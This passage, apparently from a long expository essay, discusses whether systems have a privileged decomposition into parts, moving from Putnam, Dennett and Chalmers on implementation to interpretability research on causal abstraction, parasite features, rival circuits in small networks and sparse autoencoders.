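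We can also identify a without mentioning bits, because a is 1 in exactly the states that are about to change. People who divide the system into b and c, with no separate part for a, can therefore still recognise a. No such definition works for b, because the transitions between states don't connect W with Y more closely than with Z. Under rule 1, the two engineers are recording the same sequence one step apart, since the present value of c is always the next value of b.

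Rule 2 helps the realist less. Apart from leaving every state in place, the only rearrangement that preserves its transitions swaps W with X and Y with Z together. This keeps all three groupings and flips the values of b and c. So the test that showed the choice between b and c is conventional under rule 1 excludes no bit under rule 2. A distinction can pass the invariance test without marking off a real part, even though the test can show that some distinctions are conventional.

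Putnam once defended the appeal to shared structure but came to think it failed. In *Realism and Reason* (1977), he imagines a world that is just a straight line. One account of this world includes both points and line segments. Another includes only segments and treats a point as a series of ever shorter segments that close in on a place. Putnam had regarded these accounts as equivalent, like two projections of the same map, with the segments as what stays the same in both. But a third account recognises only segments whose end points correspond to fractions, and constructs the other segments from these. Its segments could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out, which is impossible for the segments of the first two accounts, so even the number of objects differs between the accounts.

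Putnam adds examples from physics, where we can treat fields as objects or do without them by letting particles act on one another at a distance. The more such alternatives we accept, the fewer properties all the accounts share. He feared that nothing would remain except a bare "thing in itself" that nobody could describe. But in his example with segments, the three accounts still share a great deal, even though they disagree about how many objects there are. They agree about which of their common segments overlap and how the lengths of those segments compare. Putnam also says that someone who knew what happened in every segment of the third account would have a complete description of all events.

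What two descriptions share also depends on how we translate between them. To translate "point" into the language of segments, we could use segments with lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. Both work, and Putnam sees no fact that would make either one the right translation. *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure* raises a similar difficulty about theories from different periods. An equation for the path of a thrown ball describes nothing in nature until we specify the space the ball moves through and the vantage point from which we measure its motion. If earlier scientists lacked the framework we now use to interpret their equations, realists who find the same structure in old and new theories may have put it in the old ones themselves. The engineers avoid this problem because both refer to the same four states.

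Even so, what they share may be too little to explain how the system works. Suppose another lamp lights up whenever b is 1, so that it flashes while the system alternates between Y and Z. The first engineer explains the flashing by saying that a stays at 1 and makes b flip at every step. A list of transitions, together with the fact that the lamp is on in X and Z, also implies the flashing, but the list does not mention any parts. Such a list is easy to use for four states, but for a system of 100 bits it would have 2<sup>100</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

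The realist can add to the shared structure the claim that the system *can* be divided into a fixed bit and a bit that flips when the fixed bit is 1. This claim helps to explain the flashing, and everyone can accept it, whichever division they use. But everyone can also accept that the system can be divided into two bits that exchange values. Once the shared structure includes both claims, it is hard to distinguish from the pluralist's many structures.

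### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if it provides some description of the data that is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example uses six pictures, each made of ten rows of 90 dots. A program printed five black bars by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, while random noise changed some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but it is often shorter to send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to specify the position of one dot, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes about 90 bits, and the rule adds a few more. In the noisiest picture, nobody can see any bars, and the list of exceptions is so long that the rule saves nothing.

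This is a substantial condition, unlike the structural claims that Newman criticised. There are 2<sup>900</sup> possible pictures of this size, but fewer than 2<sup>890</sup> messages shorter than 890 bits. So whatever code we choose in advance, fewer than one picture in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Dennett points out that we can't avoid this limit by giving each picture a short name, because a system that names every possible picture would need names as long as 900 bits.

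A real pattern can also consist of things that do not appear in the most basic description. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step, and otherwise it will be off. No cell ever moves, but a group of five on cells, called a glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows about gliders can make some predictions without calculating every cell, though stray cells may make those predictions wrong. The glider and cell descriptions differ in their level of detail, so they are not rival decompositions.

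Dennett thinks there can also be rival patterns at the same level. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who use different accounts of a woman's beliefs and desires to bet on what she will do. Out of 100 bets, they agree and win 80 times, agree and lose 6 times, and disagree 14 times, winning 7 of those each. Each is right 87 times and dismisses the other 13 cases as noise. They might disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, or about something far more serious. If neither can find a regularity in the other's wins that would improve their own predictions, Dennett sees nothing that would make only one of the accounts a description of her real beliefs. There would be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in what she does.

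Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett objects that the scales never conflict, whereas Brown and Jones sometimes predict different actions. He accepts that a close look at the woman's brain just before she acts would often reveal what she was about to do. But he doesn't think it would show which interpreter was right, because it abandons the level of beliefs and desires, at which both had already allowed for some errors. His conclusion therefore depends on keeping the level of description fixed. In a footnote, he mentions a case closer to the engineers' dispute, in which two people agree exactly about what a device will do but interpret it as different Turing machines (idealised computers), and so disagree about which of its actions are errors. He thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

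James McAllister doubts that patterns can tell us what is real. In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, he points out that we can regard any data set as a simple pattern plus noise, so the choice of pattern seems to be a matter of stipulation. Dennett's test excludes many of these choices. A chequerboard of single dots matches only half the dots in a perfect picture of the bars, so listing the exceptions would make the description no shorter than one that gives every dot. But more than one pattern may pass the test. *Model selection and the multiplicity of patterns in empirical data* (2007) criticises statistical methods that select a single model as the closest to the truth, because many data sets contain several patterns. Temperatures recorded at one place, for instance, show daily and yearly cycles, and longer ones linked to sunspots. These cycles can all be real because they add up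 to the recorded temperatures. Brown's and Jones's patterns cannot be combined this way, since they sometimes imply different actions.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system clearly has it, a short computer program can do the interpreting. The blank sheet that van Fraassen described as a perfect map of Paris would presumably fail, because the program would have to list the bumps and streets one by one. If the box contains switches for a and b, a program that reads b from one switch could be slightly shorter than one that works out c by comparing two. That would give b a small advantage, although it may seem strange for reality to depend on one extra step in a program. If the box contains a dial, the result could depend on the order of the settings.

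Ladyman and Ross use Dennett's idea to defend structural realism, identifying the world's modal structure with real patterns in observational data. A real pattern in their sense also has to support predictions beyond the data already collected. Structural realists can then make a claim that could be false no matter how many things there are, because most possible data sets contain hardly any pattern. *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure* objects that scientists still need a theoretical framework to connect the abstract mathematics of particle physics with the patterns they find in experiments, and that this framework may not survive a change of theory. The test also doesn't guarantee a single decomposition. Under rule 1, the laws for b and c are equally short and predict the same states, so if one is a real pattern, the other is too.

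### Four positions

The table sets out four positions that someone can take when several decompositions are equally adequate.

| Position | What it implies about b and c under rule 1 | What its defenders must show |
|---|---|---|
| One privileged decomposition | At most one of them is a real part, even if nobody can find out which | That something other than convenience favours one decomposition, and that we could have a reason to believe it |
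| Shared structure | The transitions and a are real, and the choice between b and c is conventional | Which descriptions count as adequate, how to translate between them, and that what they share can explain the system's behaviour |
| Many real structures | Both are real parts | That the structures are compatible, and that the test for real structures excludes arbitrary ones |
| Structure relative to use | Each is a part only for people who describe the system with it | Why some descriptions succeed and others fail if structure depends on how people use them |

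People who take structure to be relative to use have to explain why a description doesn't work just because someone wants it to. Dennett raises this problem for Richard Rorty, whom he takes to believe that patterns exist only in the eyes of the beholders. Sailors off the coast of Maine do better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, obviously because the chart correctly shows where the hazards are. Van Fraassen can agree, but he has to explain how the chart can be right about the coast if the coast has no privileged division into parts. He could say that the coast determines where the hazards are, even though the sailors decide what counts as a hazard for their ship.

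Someone could take different positions on different systems. For example, they could hold that a box with two separate switches has a privileged decomposition, but that the choice between b and c is conventional for a box with a dial.

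## Which computation a system carries out

A desktop computer seems to have a privileged decomposition, because engineers designed its chips so that some voltages count as 0 and others as 1, and programmers can say which program it is running. But brains have no designers, and nobody decides how a trained neural network does its task. Psychologists still explain behaviour by saying that the brain carries out one computation rather than another, and some researchers explain neural networks in the same way. Both groups need an account of what makes a physical system carry out, or implement, a particular computation.

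In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe an early view that they trace to Putnam's work in the 1960s. For a system to carry out a computation, this view requires only that the system's physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the system's changes match the computation's steps.

### Putnam's argument

In 1988, Putnam argued that this standard is far too easy to meet, because every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs. An open system is one that outside influences can affect, such as a rock lying in the sun. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from one to another. The four-state system under rule 1 is an automaton without inputs, because its present state alone determines the next one.

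Suppose this automaton starts in state Y, so that it alternates between Y and Z, and suppose we watch a rock for six minutes. Light, heat and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering the rock slightly, and Putnam assumed that an open system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let r₁ be the set of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, r₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. We can then define two larger states:

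Y = r₁ or r₃ or r₅

Z = r₂ or r₄ or r₆

During the six minutes, the rock goes through Y, Z, Y, Z, Y and Z, as the automaton's rule requires. Putnam thought these transitions were also causal, because the laws of physics and outside influences determine that the rock passes from each set of states to the next. For a different automaton, we would only have to change how we define the sets.

For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam reached the weaker conclusion that a system implements every automaton that matches inputs to outputs in the same way it does. If so, psychologists could find out what answers people give, but there would be no further fact about which method people use to reach them.

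Putnam's trick resembles the one with the four coins. The rock is in state Y every other minute only because we defined Y as a list of what happened in those minutes.

### Counterfactuals and separate parts

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. Under the automaton's rule, a system that started in W would stay there, but no state of the rock corresponds to W. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock might also have entered a state not included in the mapping. Chalmers holds that a system implements a computation only if it would also have made the right transitions from the states it never entered.

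Chalmers saw that this condition is not enough. Suppose a box contains a dial with four positions, W, X, Y and Z, and a clock that counts ticks without ever repeating a reading. We interpret each combination of dial position and clock reading as the state the four-state system would reach if it started in the state on the dial and ran for that many steps. If the dial is at W, the box always counts as being in W, and if the dial is at Y, the box counts as being in Y after an even number of ticks and in Z after an odd number. This gives the right transitions from every starting state, but only because we worked them out ourselves and wrote them into the mapping.

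So Chalmers added a condition using what he called a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of values, such as those of a and b. Each item in the list has to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these parts have to affect one another according to the rule. The box doesn't meet this condition. We could read a from the dial, counting W and X as 0 and Y and Z as 1, but then we would have to read b from the clock. The clock keeps ticking wherever the dial points, while b should flip only when a is 1.

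This condition decides between some decompositions that otherwise fit equally well. If a box that follows rule 1 contains one switch for a and another for b, it meets the condition under the first engineer's description but not under the second's, because c has no part of its own. In other cases, two descriptions meet the condition equally well.

### A device that computes AND and OR

Oron Shagrir describes devices whose physical behaviour fits two different computations. Suppose a device has two input wires and one output wire, each of which can carry a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To determine which logical operation the device performs, we have to decide whether a middle voltage counts as 0 or as 1.

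| Input voltages | Output voltage | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, middle | Middle | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, low | Middle | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, low | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

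If middle counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If middle counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both descriptions meet Chalmers's conditions because the table covers every possible input and the three wires are separate parts.

We can also turn an ordinary AND gate into an OR gate by calling its high voltage 0 and its low voltage 1, but this only renames the same two groups of voltages, whereas the two descriptions here use different groups. These descriptions still have the same form, because exchanging 0 and 1 turns the table for AND into the table for OR. They are related much as the descriptions with b and with c are under rule 1.

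Both descriptions can be true, since both follow from a more detailed description that keeps all three voltages. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several computations, as long as it does not implement all of them. But anyone who wants to explain what the device does by naming *the* computation it performs needs a reason to choose one description over the other.

One proposal is to look at the device's task in a larger system. If the device controls a lock that opens only at a high voltage, middle and low voltages have the same effect, and AND is the natural description of what it computes. If it controls an alarm that sounds at any voltage above low, the natural description is OR. If the same wire runs to both the lock and the alarm, the task gives no reason to prefer either answer.

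Another proposal is to look at the environment. Suppose each input wire comes from a smoke detector that sends a low voltage in clean air, a middle voltage in thin smoke and a high voltage in thick smoke. An installer who wants to detect any smoke has a reason to group the middle voltage with the high one, while an installer who wants to detect only thick smoke would group it with the low one.

Shagrir himself uses what the states represent to decide which computation the device performs. If middle and high voltages both represent smoke, the device computes OR. This works well for wires attached to smoke detectors, because we can establish what their voltages represent without first identifying the computation. It is harder to apply inside a brain. Geiger and colleagues point out that, on many philosophers' theories, an internal state represents something partly because of its role in a computation.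 If we need to know the computation to find out what a state represents, we can't use that to choose the computation.

All three proposals imply that two physically identical devices can perform different computations in different surroundings. A realist could accept this, because a device's surroundings are as real as the device. But the computation would then no longer be a structure that the device has by itself.

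### Causal abstraction

Researchers can observe and change every unit in an artificial neural network, which makes it easier to test claims about implementation. Many of these tests use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects are identical within both pairs or within neither, and "no" if they are identical within only one. For example, two identical squares followed by two identical circles should get a "yes".

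A simple algorithm for the task has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, two inner variables, B₁ and B₂, and an output, C:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

A network could answer every question correctly without doing anything like this. To claim that it implements the algorithm, a researcher has to find something in the network that corresponds to B₁ and B₂ and check what happens when it changes. Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The requirement is that

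τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we get the same result as if we had made the corresponding change to the algorithm and run that.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that they built by hand. For inputs that are 0 or 1, two of its units calculate

h₁ = max(0, A₁ − A₂)

h₂ = max(0, A₂ − A₁)

Both units are 0 if the first two inputs match, and one is 1 and the other 0 if they differ. The pair therefore corresponds to B₁, which is 1 when the two units are equal and 0 otherwise. A second pair corresponds to B₂, and later units compare the two pairs.

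Suppose the inputs are 0, 0, 1, 1, so the correct answer is "yes". A researcher then runs the network on 1, 0, 1, 1, which changes h₁ to 1 and leaves h₂ at 0, and copies these two values into the first run. The corresponding change in the algorithm sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 1, so the answer should become "no". The network's answer also changes to "no". Researchers call this procedure an interchange intervention because it replaces a value with the one that another input would have produced.

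Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the task and found no groups of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They found matches after rotating the space of activations, which means replacing individual units' activations with weighted sums of them. In this work, an alignment map is a one-to-one function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, from which the originals can be recovered. The researcher then looks for the algorithm's variables in the new list. Spirtes's mixed quantities C and D came from applying the same kind of function to the positions of two particles.

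More complicated maps can produce stranger results. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same task, with inner variables D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first two inputs match, but nothing else in the circuit depends on it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Suppose a map sets B₁ equal to D₁, and sets B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ is then 1 exactly when the last two inputs match, so under this map the circuit implements the algorithm above. The second engineer obtained c from a and b in a similar way.

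But intervening on the new variables is complicated. To set B₁ to 1, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and rebuild D₂ so that it compares only the last two inputs. Whether this circuit implements the algorithm depends on whether we count such a drastic change as an intervention on one variable. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps.

### The triviality theorem

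What happens if researchers permit every one-to-one map? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network can then be mapped to any algorithm for the task it performs, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
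3. In every layer, for each possible output, some activations make the network give that output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly on every input.

The algorithm must also perform the task correctly, so the theorem concerns different methods of reaching the same answers. It does not imply that a network trained to add also plays chess. The theorem covers only interventions that use values some input could produce, as interchange interventions do.

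The proof relies on there being more real numbers than inputs. Each input produces a pattern of activations in a layer. The map can rewrite these patterns as new lists of numbers, so that each position in the list holds a different number for every pattern. The number in any one position then identifies the whole pattern and the input that produced it. We can therefore choose any position to stand for B₁ and work out from its number what B₁ should be.

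The map must also make the network match the algorithm under interventions. Suppose a researcher takes the number for B₁ from input 17 and everything else from input 42. No ordinary run of the network produces this mixture, so the map may translate it back into any activations that are not already in use. Infinitely many patterns of activations make the network give the algorithm's answer for the mixture, and the map uses one of them. Enough patterns always remain to do the same for every other mixture, so the network matches the algorithm under every intervention.

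The map is in effect an enormous answer key. Like the dial and the clock, it gives the right results because somebody has worked them out and written them in. Unlike Putnam's rock, the network passes a counterfactual test, since the results are also right when researchers intervene. The network also has separate parts in one sense, because each variable has its own place in the new list, but each number in that list may depend on every unit in the layer. Someone who follows Chalmers could require the parts to be separate groups of units. That requirement would exclude these maps, but it would also exclude the rotated variables that Geiger and others found in their trained network.

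### What powerful maps find in practice

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but it may not be possible to find it. So Sutter and colleagues trained different kinds of maps and measured how often the network's output after an intervention matched the algorithm's prediction. They tested each map on cases they had not used to train it.

The experiments on the same-or-different task used small networks with three layers of 16 units, which answered more than 99 per cent of questions correctly. With linear maps, such as rotations, two algorithms fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third. One had B₁ and B₂ as inner variables, and the other had only B₁. With non-linear maps, both fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so a researcher could no longer use the fit to locate the comparison within the network.

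A third algorithm stored the first object and computed the answer from there. It matched only about half the time with every kind of map, about the same as guessing. The non-linear map exceeded 99 per cent on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but could not exceed 55 per cent when there were 1,280,000. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small to hold the complicated function that their proof describes.

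More surprisingly, a non-linear map matched the network to the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ more than 80 per cent of the time even before training, when the weights were still random. The group also tested Pythia, a family of language models of several sizes, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one inner variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times or are reversed the second time.

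Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned this task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. In the largest model, a powerful map achieved a near-perfect match from the start of training, although the model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 steps. The match with a linear map improved roughly as the model did, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

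The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network performs the task. The most likely explanation is that the untrained networks preserved enough information about their inputs for the maps to do the rest of the computation. If so, a perfect match is poor evidence about what a network computes without the map.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss real variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, while those who allow any map will find whatever algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues say they find the linear results more convincing but cannot give a formal reason.

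### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation. A researcher can use even an odd map to control the network, because the map pairs every change to the algorithm with a change to the network that has the corresponding effect. The changes are also modular, so a researcher can alter B₁ without altering B₂. They think it is hard to see what more we could ask for if we only want to control one network on a fixed list of inputs.

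They deny that every true claim about implementation explains much. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. Suppose a child succeeds at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If she uses the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, she should also succeed with arrows once she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. An answer key for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

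By this standard, an algorithm that fits less well can be the better one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches an algorithm except that it treats one pair of different inputs as the same. We could write another algorithm with this exception built in, and it would match the network perfectly. But then we could not say that the network had misrepresented the pair, since it would be doing what its algorithm required. We can call this a mistake only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, despite its worse fit.

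One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this emphasis on new cases. The match was poor when the map was trained on sentences with one set of names and tested on sentences with another. The map had apparently learned something about the particular names instead of a variable that the model uses for names in general. With familiar names, however, even maps for untrained models had passed tests on new sentences. A successful test is therefore stronger evidence when the new cases differ more from the training cases.

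Geiger and colleagues also say that nobody has been able to learn the maps the theorem describes. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but the other non-linear maps could be learned, and some worked on networks that could not do the task. So how hard a map is to find does not reliably distinguish contrived implementations from informative ones.

Their reply ranks algorithms by how well they predict behaviour in new circumstances, so the answer depends partly on which circumstances interest us. They say that good explanations suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them, and they expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks. Two algorithms might predict equally well even across all circumstances, as the descriptions with b and with c do under rule 1, though a realist could still hope that one predicts best.

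### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that permitting only linear maps, instead of more powerful ones, is not enough to solve the problem. Even a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes between inputs and one that changes the output. The result, called a parasite feature, looks like a single variable that the network uses.

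Their main example is a rule that no competent English speaker follows: masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". To see how someone could use a map to find this rule in a network, suppose two numbers in the network describe the subject of a sentence. The number g is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and n is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The network chooses "is" or "are" based on n alone. A linear map keeps g but replaces n with q = n − g.

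For "the man next to the counter", g and n are both −1, so q is 0. A researcher copies g = 1 from a sentence about a woman and leaves q at 0. Translating back gives n = q + g = 1, and the network outputs "are". The change in g altered n only because the map held q fixed, although the result makes gender appear to control the verb. Spirtes found the same ambiguity in the instruction to change one variable "and nothing else".

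Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along one direction, and close enough together within each group, compared with the distance to be covered along the output direction. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In a Pythia model with about a billion weights, they found a map that made whether the verb was singular or plural depend strongly on the subject's gender. The map consisted of a rotation followed by a linear change to only two of the resulting values.

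They found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and researchers had suggested that the model might too. If the model has a variable for carrying, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one for which the replacement often had this effect.

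The group examined the two-dimensional plane of activations that the map used. One direction in the plane separated problems with a carry from those without, but the answer changed by 10 along the perpendicular direction. Removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1 per cent. By contrast, for the genuine rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb, sentences already lay in the region of the plane that produced the right verb, so the direction that distinguished them also changed the output.

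The small loss of accuracy is strong evidence that the model does not rely on this plane to add, but it isn't conclusive because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, language models can sometimes compensate for parts that researchers remove. They also admit that it is hard to define when two directions in a network are causally independent. Their criteria include whether the directions concern unrelated things in the training data and whether moving along one direction affects how the other works.

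Parasite features are a different problem from having several adequate decompositions. Even if there were exactly one way to match an algorithm to a network, that match could be parasitic. But the work also helps the realist, because it compares what a variable does when researchers intervene with what it does when nobody interferes. A decomposition that fits the network only under intervention misdescribes how the network normally works, whatever anyone wants to use it for.

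### Theories of experience

Some philosophers, including Chalmers, hold that a system has conscious experiences if it carries out the right kind of computation. If Putnam were right about the rock, and carrying out an automaton without inputs were enough for experience, the rock would have every experience that any such automaton could produce. Chalmers designed his conditions to block this conclusion, and they exclude the rock.

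Ties such as the one between AND and OR remain. A brain made of devices with three voltages might carry out one computation if the middle voltage counts as 0 and a different one if it counts as 1. If the two computations would give rise to different experiences, defenders of the theory have to accept that the brain has both or find something that selects one. Using the brain's surroundings to select one would make experience depend on things outside the brain. Selecting the description that is more useful for predicting behaviour would be strange, because whether someone is in pain does not seem to depend on what anyone else wants to predict.

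The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory avoids the question of which computation a system performs. It starts with physical units and measures, for each set of them, how far the units constrain one another's past and future states as a whole, beyond what the parts of the set do separately. According to the theory, only the set with the highest value among overlapping sets is conscious, and the same rule determines the level of detail. The rule selects one division of the system and doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

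A maximum selects one division only if no other division has the same value. Under rule 1, any quantity that depends only on the form of the two engineers' descriptions is equal for both. To choose between them, the theory has to rely on its starting claim that some things in the system are physical units and others are not. This claim would make the choice easy if the box contained two switches, but not if it contained a dial with four positions.

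## Rival circuits and features found in trained networks

Two descriptions of a neural network can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose a network has three hidden units (units between its inputs and its output). We can list them in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. If we rearrange the weights to match each order, we get six different weight files that give the same output for every input.

We can also rescale a unit that uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged, without changing the result it passes on. Suppose the unit multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2 and adds a bias of 1. Its activation is 7, which an outgoing weight of 4 turns into 28. If we multiply the incoming weight and the bias by 10, the activation becomes 70, and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 keeps the result at 28. This works for any factor k > 0, because max(0,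 kz) = k max(0, z), where z is the unit's value before ReLU. A negative k would turn 7 into a negative number, which ReLU would replace with 0.

These changes only affect notation, like switching from inches to feet, so the six orders don't count as six explanations. Researchers who compare two networks have to match the units in one to the units in the other before they can say whether the networks differ.

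Replacing two activations with their sum and difference can change the result when a layer applies ReLU. Suppose two units hold 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we first convert them to their sum and difference, 0 and 2, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and converting back gives 1 and −1. The results differ because ReLU acts on each unit separately. The design of such a layer therefore favours the axes that correspond to single units over other directions in activation space.

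Other parts of a network have no favoured axes. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each component adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and later components read the list by taking weighted sums. If we rotated the list as a vector and adjusted all the weights that read from it or write to it, the model's output would stay the same, apart from complications such as how the model normalises the list. We therefore learn little about what the model's parts are from a number's position in the residual stream.

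### Every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports a search for rival explanations in networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate circuit. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. The researchers trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then studied how it did so.

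An explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Researchers can start with the place and look for a circuit that still gives the right answers when they remove the rest of the network, then work out which logic gate each of its units computes. Or they can start with an algorithm, written as a logical formula, and look for units that match its inner steps under interchange interventions.

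| Question | Standard | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Is there only one circuit? | The circuit on its own makes no errors on the test data | 85 circuits |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | Every unit's activations fit its logic gate | 535.8 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Does only one algorithm match the network? | A perfect match under interchange interventions | Both of the algorithms tested |
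| Does an algorithm match in only one place? | The same | 159 placements for the two algorithms |

The first approach produced 45,543 explanations and the second produced 159. None of them needed the elaborate maps used in the triviality theorem, because each variable corresponds to one or more whole units.

A circuit can have hundreds of interpretations partly because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. As with Shagrir's device, the same unit may compute OR with a low cut-off and AND with a high one. A unit can also have more than one interpretation when two gates differ only in a case that never arises. In one circuit from a second XOR network, the output unit could be computing either "not A" or "B and not A", where A and B are the values of the two units that feed it. These gates give different results only when A and B are both 0, which never happens in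 that circuit under the interpretation used.

The researchers call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but specify different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Such explanations differ on what the units represent and on the path from input to output. This definition excludes pairs in which one explanation is more detailed than the other or answers a different question.

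But some pairs of explanations in the count are not true rivals. In the second network, the group tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length and found four that matched. One computes "not both" and "at least one" and requires both results to be true. Another computes "both" and "neither" and requires both results to be false. The two formulas use the same units for these steps and differ only in which state of each unit they call true, so the difference looks like one of notation. The count of circuits may also include some that contain others, since a circuit with an unnecessary connection can still give the right answers.

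The claims about location are harder to reconcile. The formula with "not both" and "at least one" matched the second network whether "at least one" was assigned to one unit or to another. Both claims are true if they mean only that each unit can play this role in a successful test, but at most one is true if they mean that the network computes "at least one" in that unit and not in the other. Similarly, 85 circuits may each be able to compute XOR on their own, but at most one can be the only circuit that the complete network relies on.

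Larger networks had more rival explanations. When the group increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. The circuit counts are underestimates because they include only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the network. The search found no valid explanation in some networks, but no network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of one algorithm.

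Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four made no significant difference. Adding random noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training until the error was very small slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms but not the number of places where each one fitted. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

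The group also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which have only three units each. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. This is weaker evidence than a full search, but it gives no sign that the problem disappears as networks grow.

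### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a language model, single units often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for better components with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on the activations of one layer of the model. Suppose the layer has n activations, which together form the list x. The autoencoder first turns x into a longer list, f:

f = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

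Here W<sub>enc</sub> is a table of weights, b<sub>enc</sub> is a list of constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU that allows no negative numbers and sets most of the list to 0. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from f:

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>f + b<sub>dec</sub>

Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is a direction in the layer's space of activations. The rebuilt list x̂ is therefore a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its number in f, plus a constant. During training, a program adjusts all the weights and constants to reduce

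‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes using many directions or large numbers, and λ sets its weight. In a popular variant called TopK, the autoencoder keeps only the k largest numbers in f and sets the others to 0, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

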